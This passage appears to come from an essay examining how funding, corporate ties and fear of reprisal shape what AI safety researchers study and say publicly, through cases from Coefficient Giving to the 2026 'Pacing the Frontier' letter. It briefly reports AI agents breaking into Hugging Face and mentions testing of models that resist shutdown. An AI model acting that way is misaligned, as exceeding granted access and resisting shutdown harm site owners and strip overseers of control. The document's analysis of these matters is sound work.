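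Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to deal with this conflict. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna said (Forbes India, *Change agents*). In October 2026 Coefficient promised a malaria charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The couple can no longer get richer from the Anthropic shares, but they and their staff still have a reason to want AI companies to do well, because the profits would help fund mosquito nets.

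The OpenAI Foundation has a more obvious conflict of interest. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its programme on "AI resilience", which includes model safety (Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026)). The foundation has promised at least $1 billion in grants in 2026, though much will go to health research. It has little record as a funder so far. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit cut its spending from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and gave away only $7.6 million in 2024.

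Anthropic's staff may soon matter more than any of these funders. The company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have pledged shares worth billions. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two AI companies' share listings. Anthropic listed its shares in November. If its founders and staff own a tenth of a company worth $965 billion and give a tenth of their holdings to AI safety, they would give nearly $10 billion, or almost ten years of Coefficient's current spending on the subject. Much of the safety community would then depend for its budget on the success of a company it is supposed to scrutinise.

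Existing funding already creates potential conflicts of interest. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July 2026, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, Stan reports. The money therefore came from a couple who had invested in OpenAI's closest rival. This doesn't affect whether Redwood's findings were accurate, but OpenAI could fairly mention it.

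### Choosing people and topics

Donors say openly that they choose people who share their concerns. Most of Tallinn's grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, and his published priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. This kind of preference is normal, since a cancer charity also prefers applicants who think cancer is important. But if donors pay 500 worried people to work on AI risk for ten years, while sceptics take other jobs, this selection effect will make people in the field look far more worried than researchers as a whole, and the number of worried specialists will depend partly on how much the donors give.

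Funders also influence what those specialists study. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites people to found organisations to work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, stopped funding several subjects, including the possible moral status of AI systems. Longview now has a fund for work on AI moral status and Macroscopic also supports it, so a topic can survive losing its biggest donor if other funders are interested.

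Funding for research on other harms from AI can be very small by comparison. The European AI & Society Fund distributed €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). The amount it distributed is under 1% of what Coefficient committed to AI safety that year. This is only one fund, and researchers who study discrimination or privacy can also apply to ordinary research councils, but the difference helps to explain why some of them resent the attention that extinction gets.

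Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that maintains the forum LessWrong, thinks concern for the reputation of one donor, Dustin Moskovitz, has narrowed the whole field. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises his view that Moskovitz became more worried about his public image around 2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy could then fund a project only if it was obviously safe for his reputation. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, complained in *lukeprog's quick takes* about growing misconceptions over what it funded and why. He said most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons for declining a grant were wrong. One reader still wondered whether Good Ventures would not fund right-of-centre policy work, since Muehlhauser hadn't ruled this out.

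Habryka has wanted money for his own projects, so he isn't neutral. But his criticism doesn't seem to have made him an outcast. In 2026 he announced a grantmaking fund, Lightcone Commons, and the bulletin lists Moskovitz among the fund's initial donors.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create the year before. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Politico also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that might benefit from a licensing system. Horizon says that it takes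 no positions on policy and that its funders play no part in choosing or placing fellows.

Even if this is entirely true, the concern remains. A senator's office where nobody understands machine learning will gladly accept a free expert. If most of the free experts come from a programme whose main donor worries about catastrophe, the senator will probably hear more about catastrophe, even if nobody ever tells a fellow what to say. But the senator can ignore the fellow, and the reporting didn't identify a law that would have been different without one.

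Two months later Politico found that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed AI fellows in Congress with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Those companies have a much more direct interest in legislation than Moskovitz does, so any objection on principle to the Horizon fellows applies at least as strongly to these.

### Technology companies and academic research

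The best-known count of corporate money in academic AI is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They used the CVs and websites of tenure-track computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to find out who had funded their work. Just over half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from a large technology company at some point, as had 58% of those who worked on AI. They also traced the funding of 33 professors who had written about AI ethics in *Nature* or *Science*, and found that all but one had received grants from such companies or worked for them.

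These percentages measure how common the funding is, but not how much it matters. A professor who accepted one small gift ten years ago counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google. Many professors disclosed too little to be classified, and a sample of four elite universities is weak evidence about other universities. The study also didn't test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones.

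A later, larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025), covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies are good at picking strong researchers and can offer computing power that universities can't afford. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another, so a company's choice of topics could spread well beyond the researchers it funded.

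*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compares 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. In these papers, corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems in deployed products, such as bias, declined. Companies therefore seem to favour funding work on alignment over work on the harms that products are already causing. Their motive may be commercial rather than a fear of extinction, since alignment research also makes a chatbot more obedient and easier to sell.

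### Groups that call the concern a panic

The funding of sceptical organisations gets less attention than Coefficient's. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, argue that extreme rhetoric about AI could lead politicians to adopt rules that stop useful innovation. They concede that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats", but think talk of existential risk draws attention away from the other threats. They also promise to identify the incentives behind the alarm.

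Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley, who wrote the primer, also work at institutions whose backers have interests. Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google lists among the organisations it supports. Barkley works at the Abundance Institute, which grew out of a research centre at Utah State University that the Charles Koch Foundation helped to establish. The foundation's money comes from an industrial fortune whose owner has long opposed regulation. The primer also quotes the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to a think tank whose supporters include large technology companies. Marc Andreessen, whose June 2023 essay called fear of AI a moral panic, invests in AI companies.

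Thierer, however, was writing about "technopanics" in 2013, so Google didn't need to persuade him, and a free-market think tank would probably oppose AI licensing even without money from technology companies. Researchers worried about AI risk offer the same defence when critics mention Moskovitz's funding, and it is equally reasonable in both cases. But it also means that the number of sceptical reports from such organisations partly reflects their donors' preferences.

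### Criticising the people who pay

In 2021 two researchers on existential risk, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might increase the danger. They objected in particular to a "techno-utopian approach" that defined existential risk in terms of moral beliefs most people don't share. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic decisions about how to respond to these risks.

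Cremer described the paper's reception in a post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Much of the safety community grew out of it, and Moskovitz and Tuna draw on its ideas. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, then in its 28th version, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they were likely to disagree. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. She said some reviewers had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend important funders. According to Cremer, senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures might make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked them but didn't want their names connected with the criticism.

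Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were justified, but that a field where people had them was "neither free nor fair" either way. She didn't claim that any funder had threatened her.

Funders replied within days. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to find money for detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. A representative of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted it would be angry "didn't speak for" it. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also said he was interested in funding critiques. The following year, effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement.

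Other readers blamed the paper itself. One attributed much of the hostility to its covering too much, asserting more than it proved and ignoring the obvious counterarguments. The same reader asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant in practice, and whether anyone had really threatened to withdraw funding. Another complained that the paper misrepresented the philosopher Nick Bostrom by treating his conditional argument for global surveillance as a recommendation. Cremer replied that the issue was how readers would take Bostrom's argument, and that critics were demanding a standard of proof that nobody applied to more orthodox papers.

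It later emerged that Émile Torres, a former member of the movement who had accused some of its leading thinkers of sympathy with white supremacy, had originally been a co-author. Some members felt misled, because reviewers who disliked the paper might have been reacting to Torres and not to its criticism of the field. Others thought a threat to withdraw funding would be just as bad whoever had written the paper. Torres's involvement makes Cremer's account weaker evidence of how the field treats ordinary critics, but it doesn't explain why her colleagues expected funders to punish them.

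Her account is therefore good evidence that some researchers feared their funders, but not that the funders retaliated. The funders' assurances can't fully settle whether they did. Open Philanthropy turned down the great majority of proposals, often without saying why, so a critic who was rejected couldn't tell whether the criticism had caused it. A well-meaning funder could also mistake criticism it disliked for bad work. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer was still describing existential risk studies as a field "funded, populated, and driven by" effective altruists. Cremer and Kemp eventually published their paper as a chapter in an academic anthology in September 2024.

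### OpenAI's contract with Epoch

A funder can also use a contract to restrict what an organisation reveals, as OpenAI did with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The following month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

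Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had been wrong not to be more open. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set to check for this. The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so this result doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated.

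Epoch's data often appears in arguments about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, though the dispute wasn't about extinction. In February 2025, weeks after the dispute, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $4.1 million to Epoch, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, has said publicly that he isn't very concerned about a violent AI takeover and that on balance he supports faster development. He disagreed with much of the safety community, so the grant suggests that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, doesn't fund only people who repeat its views.

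### The subpoenas of 2025

OpenAI has also demanded to know who pays its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI sought his private messages about California's SB 53, which Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Both groups denied taking money from Musk.

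Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that it was reasonable for the company to want to know who was behind such groups. He said subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, who had given $10 million to another subpoenaed group, the Future of Life Institute, a decade earlier. But it didn't need Encode's messages about a state bill to find out whether Musk was funding the group. Joshua Achiam, by then head of mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

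Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena is expensive. A lawyer who charges $600 an hour and spends 100 hours on it would bill $60,000. That is a trivial amount for OpenAI, but it could pay much of an employee's salary at a small nonprofit. Other small groups may have decided that criticising OpenAI wasn't worth the risk, though nobody has counted them.

### Whether money changes conclusions

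Medical researchers have measured how funding affects conclusions. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 34% more likely than other studies to reach a favourable conclusion, so if 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were not obviously worse by the usual measures of quality, so the difference probably came from subtler choices, such as what to compare the drug with and which results to emphasise.

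That method needs many studies of similar questions, with measurable results and different sponsors. Two teams can give the same pill to similar patients and count how many recover, but there is no comparable outcome to count when two forecasters disagree about extinction. Suppose researchers with Coefficient grants put the risk at 20% on average and researchers with corporate grants put it at 2%. The money could have changed either group's views, or both sets of funders could have chosen people who already agreed with them. There is also no large group of experts without an interested sponsor or employer to compare them with. Some critics claim that predictions of imminent superintelligence attract grants, but this is hard to test for the same reasons.

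Researchers could apply the method to narrower questions, such as how well a particular model does on a test. The gap between OpenAI's result on FrontierMath and Epoch's is a crude example, though a fair comparison would need both to test the same version in the same way. Enough such pairs could show whether companies' own tests overstate their models' performance. It is plausible that money also changes the conclusions of forecasts of catastrophe, but no one has measured this effect.

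### Jaan Tallinn's call for a halt

Tallinn's case suggests that experts' views do not always follow their money. Despite his stake in Anthropic, he told the BBC that governments should impose a moratorium on training the most advanced models, according to Fakti.bg. He warned that AI could otherwise lead to human extinction within a few years. He has held roughly this position since at least March 2023, when he signed the open letter asking labs to pause for six months.

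A ban on training better models would probably have made Anthropic's shares much less valuable, because investors were paying for the company's future growth. The ban might still have protected Anthropic from new competitors, since Tallinn would let companies go on using existing models.

Tallinn's words alone cost him little, because one interview is unlikely to bring about a moratorium. If his stake were worth $1 billion, a moratorium would halve its value, and speaking out raised the chance of a moratorium by 0.01 percentage points, his expected loss would be $50,000. His grants are much stronger evidence that he believes what he says. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away about $35 million in 2025, mostly to reduce existential risk, and Tallinn wants some of his money to support restrictions that would hurt his own investment. He has also spent years building a reputation and a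 network of organisations around this danger, so he would find it embarrassing to change his mind. Still, his behaviour is very hard to explain unless his stated beliefs are sincere.

The people he funds aren't independent of him just because he is sincere. The fund made 89 grants in 2025, and potential applicants for the next round can read his priorities before they apply.

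## Why researchers withhold their views, and when they stop

Some researchers who fear AI keep quiet even though no contract, manager or funder requires them to. They may want a minister to take them seriously, or think that only a modest policy could pass. They have most often withheld their opinions about what to do. In 2022 a safety researcher could tell her friends that AI might kill everyone without surprising them, but very few people said that companies should therefore stop building it.

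### Slowing AI as an avoided topic

Katja Grace (2022), who runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to explain this gap in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She described people who expected superintelligence to be deadly, spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good one, gave up, and still dismissed slowing the technology down as unrealistic. She thought they were applying very different standards of ambition to the two projects. Persuading companies and governments to go slower might be extremely hard, but so is building a safe machine, capable of taking over the world, before anyone else builds a dangerous one.

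People gave her many arguments for leaving the subject alone. They said that America might lose a race to less careful countries, that criticism would mostly discourage the most conscientious companies, and that regulators wouldn't understand the technology well enough to help. Some thought safety research was most useful just before dangerous systems arrived, so an early delay would achieve little. Researchers who found these arguments convincing thought slowing down AI development was a bad idea and weren't hiding their views.

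Grace also suspected less respectable motives. Many people in AI safety had friends who worked on making AI more capable, and asking those friends to slow down felt hostile. Others hated to sound like Luddites, or hoped that AI would arrive in time to save their own generation from death. The phrase "slowing down AI" made some people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they quickly dropped the idea. She agreed with another writer that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic. She argued that restraint is ordinary, since governments and scientists have held back human cloning, nuclear power and much medical research over worries about safety or ethics.

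Grace stressed that she had seen only a small part of a large community, and her list of motives is informed guesswork. But she had the impression that people moved towards her view when she argued with them in person. That suggests they hadn't already thought the idea through and rejected it, though they may just have been agreeable. Three months later, thousands of people signed the public letter asking labs to pause for six months, and after that it was hard to call the subject unmentionable.

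### The charge of lying

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who had co-founded the AI company Conjecture, accused the safety community of hiding its real views. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they wrote that too many people had described the same approach to them. These people thought it would be great if progress towards human-level AI stopped, but considered this infeasible. So they argued for something milder in public and, without saying anything false, kept quiet about what they really wanted so that politicians would go on listening to them.

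Leahy and Alfour called this lying, arguing that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying whatever the motive. They also thought it was bad strategy, because when they told politicians that AI development should stop, they often heard that most of the safety community disagreed. Their main example was responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. They said many people praised these policies much more loudly than they admitted to wanting a halt. They accused Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, of the "loudest silence".

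Suppose an adviser believes that all frontier training should stop, but tells a minister only that she supports compulsory safety tests. If he asks whether the tests would be enough and she says yes, she has lied. If he doesn't ask, she has said nothing false, but he is just as misinformed, because he leaves thinking that tests would satisfy her. Leahy and Alfour would call this a lie too, though most people would probably use a gentler word.

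Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and that he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. He had published his estimates of the danger that same year, which mostly supports his claim.

Another commenter, who was friendly with many of the people Leahy and Alfour attacked, thought the two had got those people's beliefs wrong. In the commenter's view, many of them expected policies short of a halt to bring the risk below 10%. The commenter roughly guessed the risk at 35% but thought a regulator could cut it to under 5% with well-designed scaling policies. Stopping only the training of large models might achieve little, because chips would keep improving and the labs could catch up quickly afterwards. A pause that included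 the chip industry would be more useful but much harder to arrange. On this view, "we should stop" is not a simple truth that everyone privately accepts. The commenter still agreed that avoiding true statements to stay respectable and gain power was "sketchy".

An employee of Christiano's organisation pointed out that a campaign called ControlAI, which opposed scaling policies, had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano's risk estimates. The campaign's website at first named no one behind it, and only later identified its director, who also worked at Conjecture. The initial anonymity was embarrassing for people demanding openness from others, but it doesn't affect whether the charge was true.

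Leahy and Alfour proposed an easy test in which anyone who believed that a saner world would stop could write that in public. But people who disagreed wouldn't write it either, so a refusal couldn't show whether someone was hiding the belief or didn't hold it.

### The 2025 argument over a ban

Two years later, Bagiński and Buteau made the same argument to safety staff inside the labs in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. They argued that many people who had joined a lab to make AI safer regarded the race as unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban, and that these people should say so publicly. Several lab employees responded, and their reasons differed widely.

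An OpenAI employee who opposed a ban on all AI development thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that it had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering people in the next few decades. He argued that killing everyone on Earth is very hard and that many people would act to prevent it once they saw what such systems could do. He opposed a general pause because it would deprive people of benefits and let computing power accumulate until the pause ended, but he would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. His lack of support for a ban on all AI development therefore reflected open disagreement, which he explained to a forum full of worried people.

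An Anthropic employee working on capabilities had almost the opposite view. This person called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and was about 70% sure that a global halt lasting decades would be an improvement. They stayed because they wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence. They regularly said such things inside the company and had not suffered socially for it, though they did not expect the same at other labs. When somebody asked, another participant wrote that they supported a ban and had often said so in conversation, but didn't think they had ever said it explicitly in public.

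The Google DeepMind researcher who had explained how companies approve interviews gave several reasons for refusing. He thought a ban had no realistic political prospects and that governments would probably implement one badly. He did not think alignment was so hard that every plan within current methods would fail. He expected that if he spoke out, either nobody would notice or managers would be annoyed. Senior figures might then see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers, which would reduce his colleagues' influence as well as his own. He preferred to write an internal memo. He wrote that, before concluding he was corrupt, readers should remember that he might just disagree.

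Some of these reasons are about whether a ban is a good idea, and others are about the risks of advocating one. A person with both kinds of reason may not know which is keeping him quiet. Even if this researcher came to favour a ban, he would still expect the same annoyance from his managers, and he told his critics that he would still think it unwise to speak.

A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered feeling a "vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, especially at OpenAI. Looking back, they could often find nothing concrete worth fearing. Even when they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, they were scared of making someone angry enough to fire them. This fear could have kept them quiet even if no manager had ever punished anyone for speaking.

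One critic said that elected officials had concluded the labs didn't really believe their own warnings of great risk, because the officials had not heard them ask governments to shut everyone down. The critic thought that even twelve respected people speaking up inside one lab would make a difference.

That October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a call to prohibit superintelligence. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed it, and according to the Center for AI Safety, over 50,000 people endorsed it. Later reports described people who agreed with the statement but would not sign it. These reports are second-hand, and some of those people may have said they agreed only to refuse politely. But people who were waiting for others to sign first would say the same thing.

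### Preference falsification and thresholds

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification and analysed it most fully in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He argued that when people decide what to say, they consider what they believe, what others will do to them for saying it, and how uncomfortable it is to pretend. A government or an opinion that hardly anyone privately supports can therefore look popular for decades, because each dissenter sees a crowd of apparent supporters. It can also collapse in weeks, as in Kuran's favourite example, Eastern Europe in 1989. In a poll a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

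In a 1978 paper, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used thresholds to explain how groups can behave in surprising ways. A person's threshold is the number of other people who must act before she will. Suppose a department has ten researchers who all think AI could end humanity. One will say so even if nobody else does, so her threshold is 0. Another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for the other nine.

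The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first. The one who needed one other person to speak goes next, then the one who needed two, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the researcher with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, only the first researcher would speak, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to speak.

| Department | Others who must speak before each person will | How many speak |
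|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One person needs 2 instead of 1 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| The same people after a scare makes each waiting person need one fewer | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

The average threshold is 4.6 in the silent department and 4.5 in the outspoken one. A journalist who visited both would report panic in the outspoken department and a single eccentric in the silent one, although nine of the ten people are the same and everyone holds the same belief. The number of people who speak is therefore a very poor guide to the number who are worried.

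Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, offered to hold signatures until enough colleagues had signed, so nobody would have to go first. Suppose an organiser promises the silent department to publish nothing until three people have signed. The researcher with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 can all sign, because each will appear beside two others. Their three names are enough for the person who was waiting for three, and soon all ten have signed. The signatories have to trust the organiser not to leak the list, and the offer does nothing for people who disagree with the statement.

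Researchers respond to who has spoken as well as how many. A remark from a respected team leader may matter more than remarks from twenty new recruits, and a colleague who speaks and keeps her job is more reassuring than one who speaks as she leaves. A researcher who waits for others to speak may be unsure about the danger and treating their statements as evidence, rather than hiding a belief out of fear. And because nobody knows in advance how many others must speak before a given researcher will, it is easy to explain any sudden burst of candour afterwards by making up suitable numbers.

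The model works equally well for sceptics, ten of whom could all keep quiet at a safety organisation for want of a second speaker.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", some giving only their employer's name. A copy of the public list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among them were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Neel Nanda, Evan Hubinger and the little-known Jacob Coxon. The total soon passed 1,200.

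In the 2025 debate, the DeepMind researcher said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked governments to shut everyone down, themselves included. Less than a year later, in July, more than 1,000 people signed a statement, but they asked for much less than a shutdown. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow frontier progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) pointed out that the text didn't call for a stop or even a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested this was a response to the political climate.

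The signatories also had little to fear from their bosses. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, which takes less courage than asking him to close the company, so the letter doesn't refute the DeepMind researcher's guess. It does show that a very large number of lab employees were willing to say publicly that the industry might need to slow down. Less than four years earlier, Grace had found people reluctant to discuss that subject even in private.

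Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously, including at least one Anthropic employee. Some may have been hiding from strangers online rather than from their managers. But if nearly a quarter of signatories hid their names on a mild letter with such powerful backing, a call for a ban would presumably deter many more.

Signature times would help show whether the threshold model fits. In a cascade, a few bold people should sign first, and signing should speed up as names accumulate. If people decided independently, the rate would depend mostly on when they heard about the letter. Outsiders can't do this analysis because the public list isn't in order of signing, and the most eminent names come near the top.

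### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and accused them of racing to build AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives".

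In his most quoted claim, he wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that this was not a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers instead tried to "sound sensible" in the press, while he heard the same people express fear privately. He later told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", and said he was quoting them literally.

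Two of Coxon's colleagues backed him that night while still working for Anthropic. Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that AI developers thought their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said he was speaking for himself, not for the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

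Coxon told Axios (2026) for *Scoop* that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. The timing of his departure is good evidence that he meant what he said about his own fears, but weaker evidence about his colleagues' fears, because he didn't name the executives he had heard, so outsiders can't compare their private remarks with their interviews.

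Marks's remark that senior people are more worried supports him. A lab employee had already observed that junior staff talk about extinction more than executives do. If senior people worry more but say less, they must be holding something back. But Marks was giving an impression of his colleagues, and he, Hubinger and Coxon all worked for Anthropic, the company most worried about this danger. Axios reporters added some support from outside Anthropic, writing that they had been speaking for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who had "sounded increasingly spooked and concerned".

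Coxon's claim that the people building AI generally expect it might kill everyone by 2030 was also too broad. In the same thread, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and the OpenAI employee quoted in 2025 called the odds tiny. The warnings also concerned future systems. Hubinger said that current models were not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN the same, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

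The day after the resignation, Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. According to Axios, he wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Whatever Leahy and Alfour thought of his silence in 2023, a wish to sound sensible to OpenAI's investors can't explain these statements.

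Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published his call for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman supported it. Coxon probably deserves only some of the credit that many people gave him, and he may have influenced the timing of Amodei's statement more than its content. Amodei had signed the July letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) shows that Altman was already saying in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

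### The charge of coordination

Enthusiasts for faster AI development said that Coxon's exit was part of a coordinated plot to win global regulations that would suit the largest companies, and that some effective altruists had promoted his exit for this purpose. Coxon said in the Hindustan Times article that he had decided to leave on his own, and had then asked friends and members of the safety community for advice. Those people, including researchers at nonprofits that have warned of catastrophe for years, quickly spread his statement. Some of the nonprofits' funders have links to effective altruism.

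There was some coordination, in that people who already agreed with Coxon helped him to be heard, as people in any political movement would. That could partly account for the post's more than 100 million views, but it gives no reason to think that Coxon, Hubinger or Marks was lying about what they believed. Public relations would be an odd motive for a post accusing Anthropic of irresponsibility a few weeks before the company planned to sell shares. Some people read Hubinger's reply as fear marketing, while others called it a disastrous gaffe.

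It would be more damaging if the safety community had chosen the timing, or had drafted the text to make private opinion at the labs sound more uniform than it was. Nobody has published evidence that it did either, though Coxon's friends could have influenced his wording without leaving evidence.

Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. He says he only repeated in public what AI researchers say to one another. Fortune (2026) made a similar point less kindly, noting that more senior people had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023, and that the difference this time was the size of the audience.

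### The Palisade interviews

In late September Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models resist shutdown, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Nanda said it was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said he would leave DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk.

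Mary Phuong, a DeepMind researcher, responded to the suspicion that warnings about AI's dangers were marketing by telling viewers that they should absolutely distrust her because a lab pays her (Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes her in Italian). Viewers should probably take her advice and look for reasons that don't depend on her word. But her salary gives her a reason to play down the danger as well as a reason to exaggerate it.

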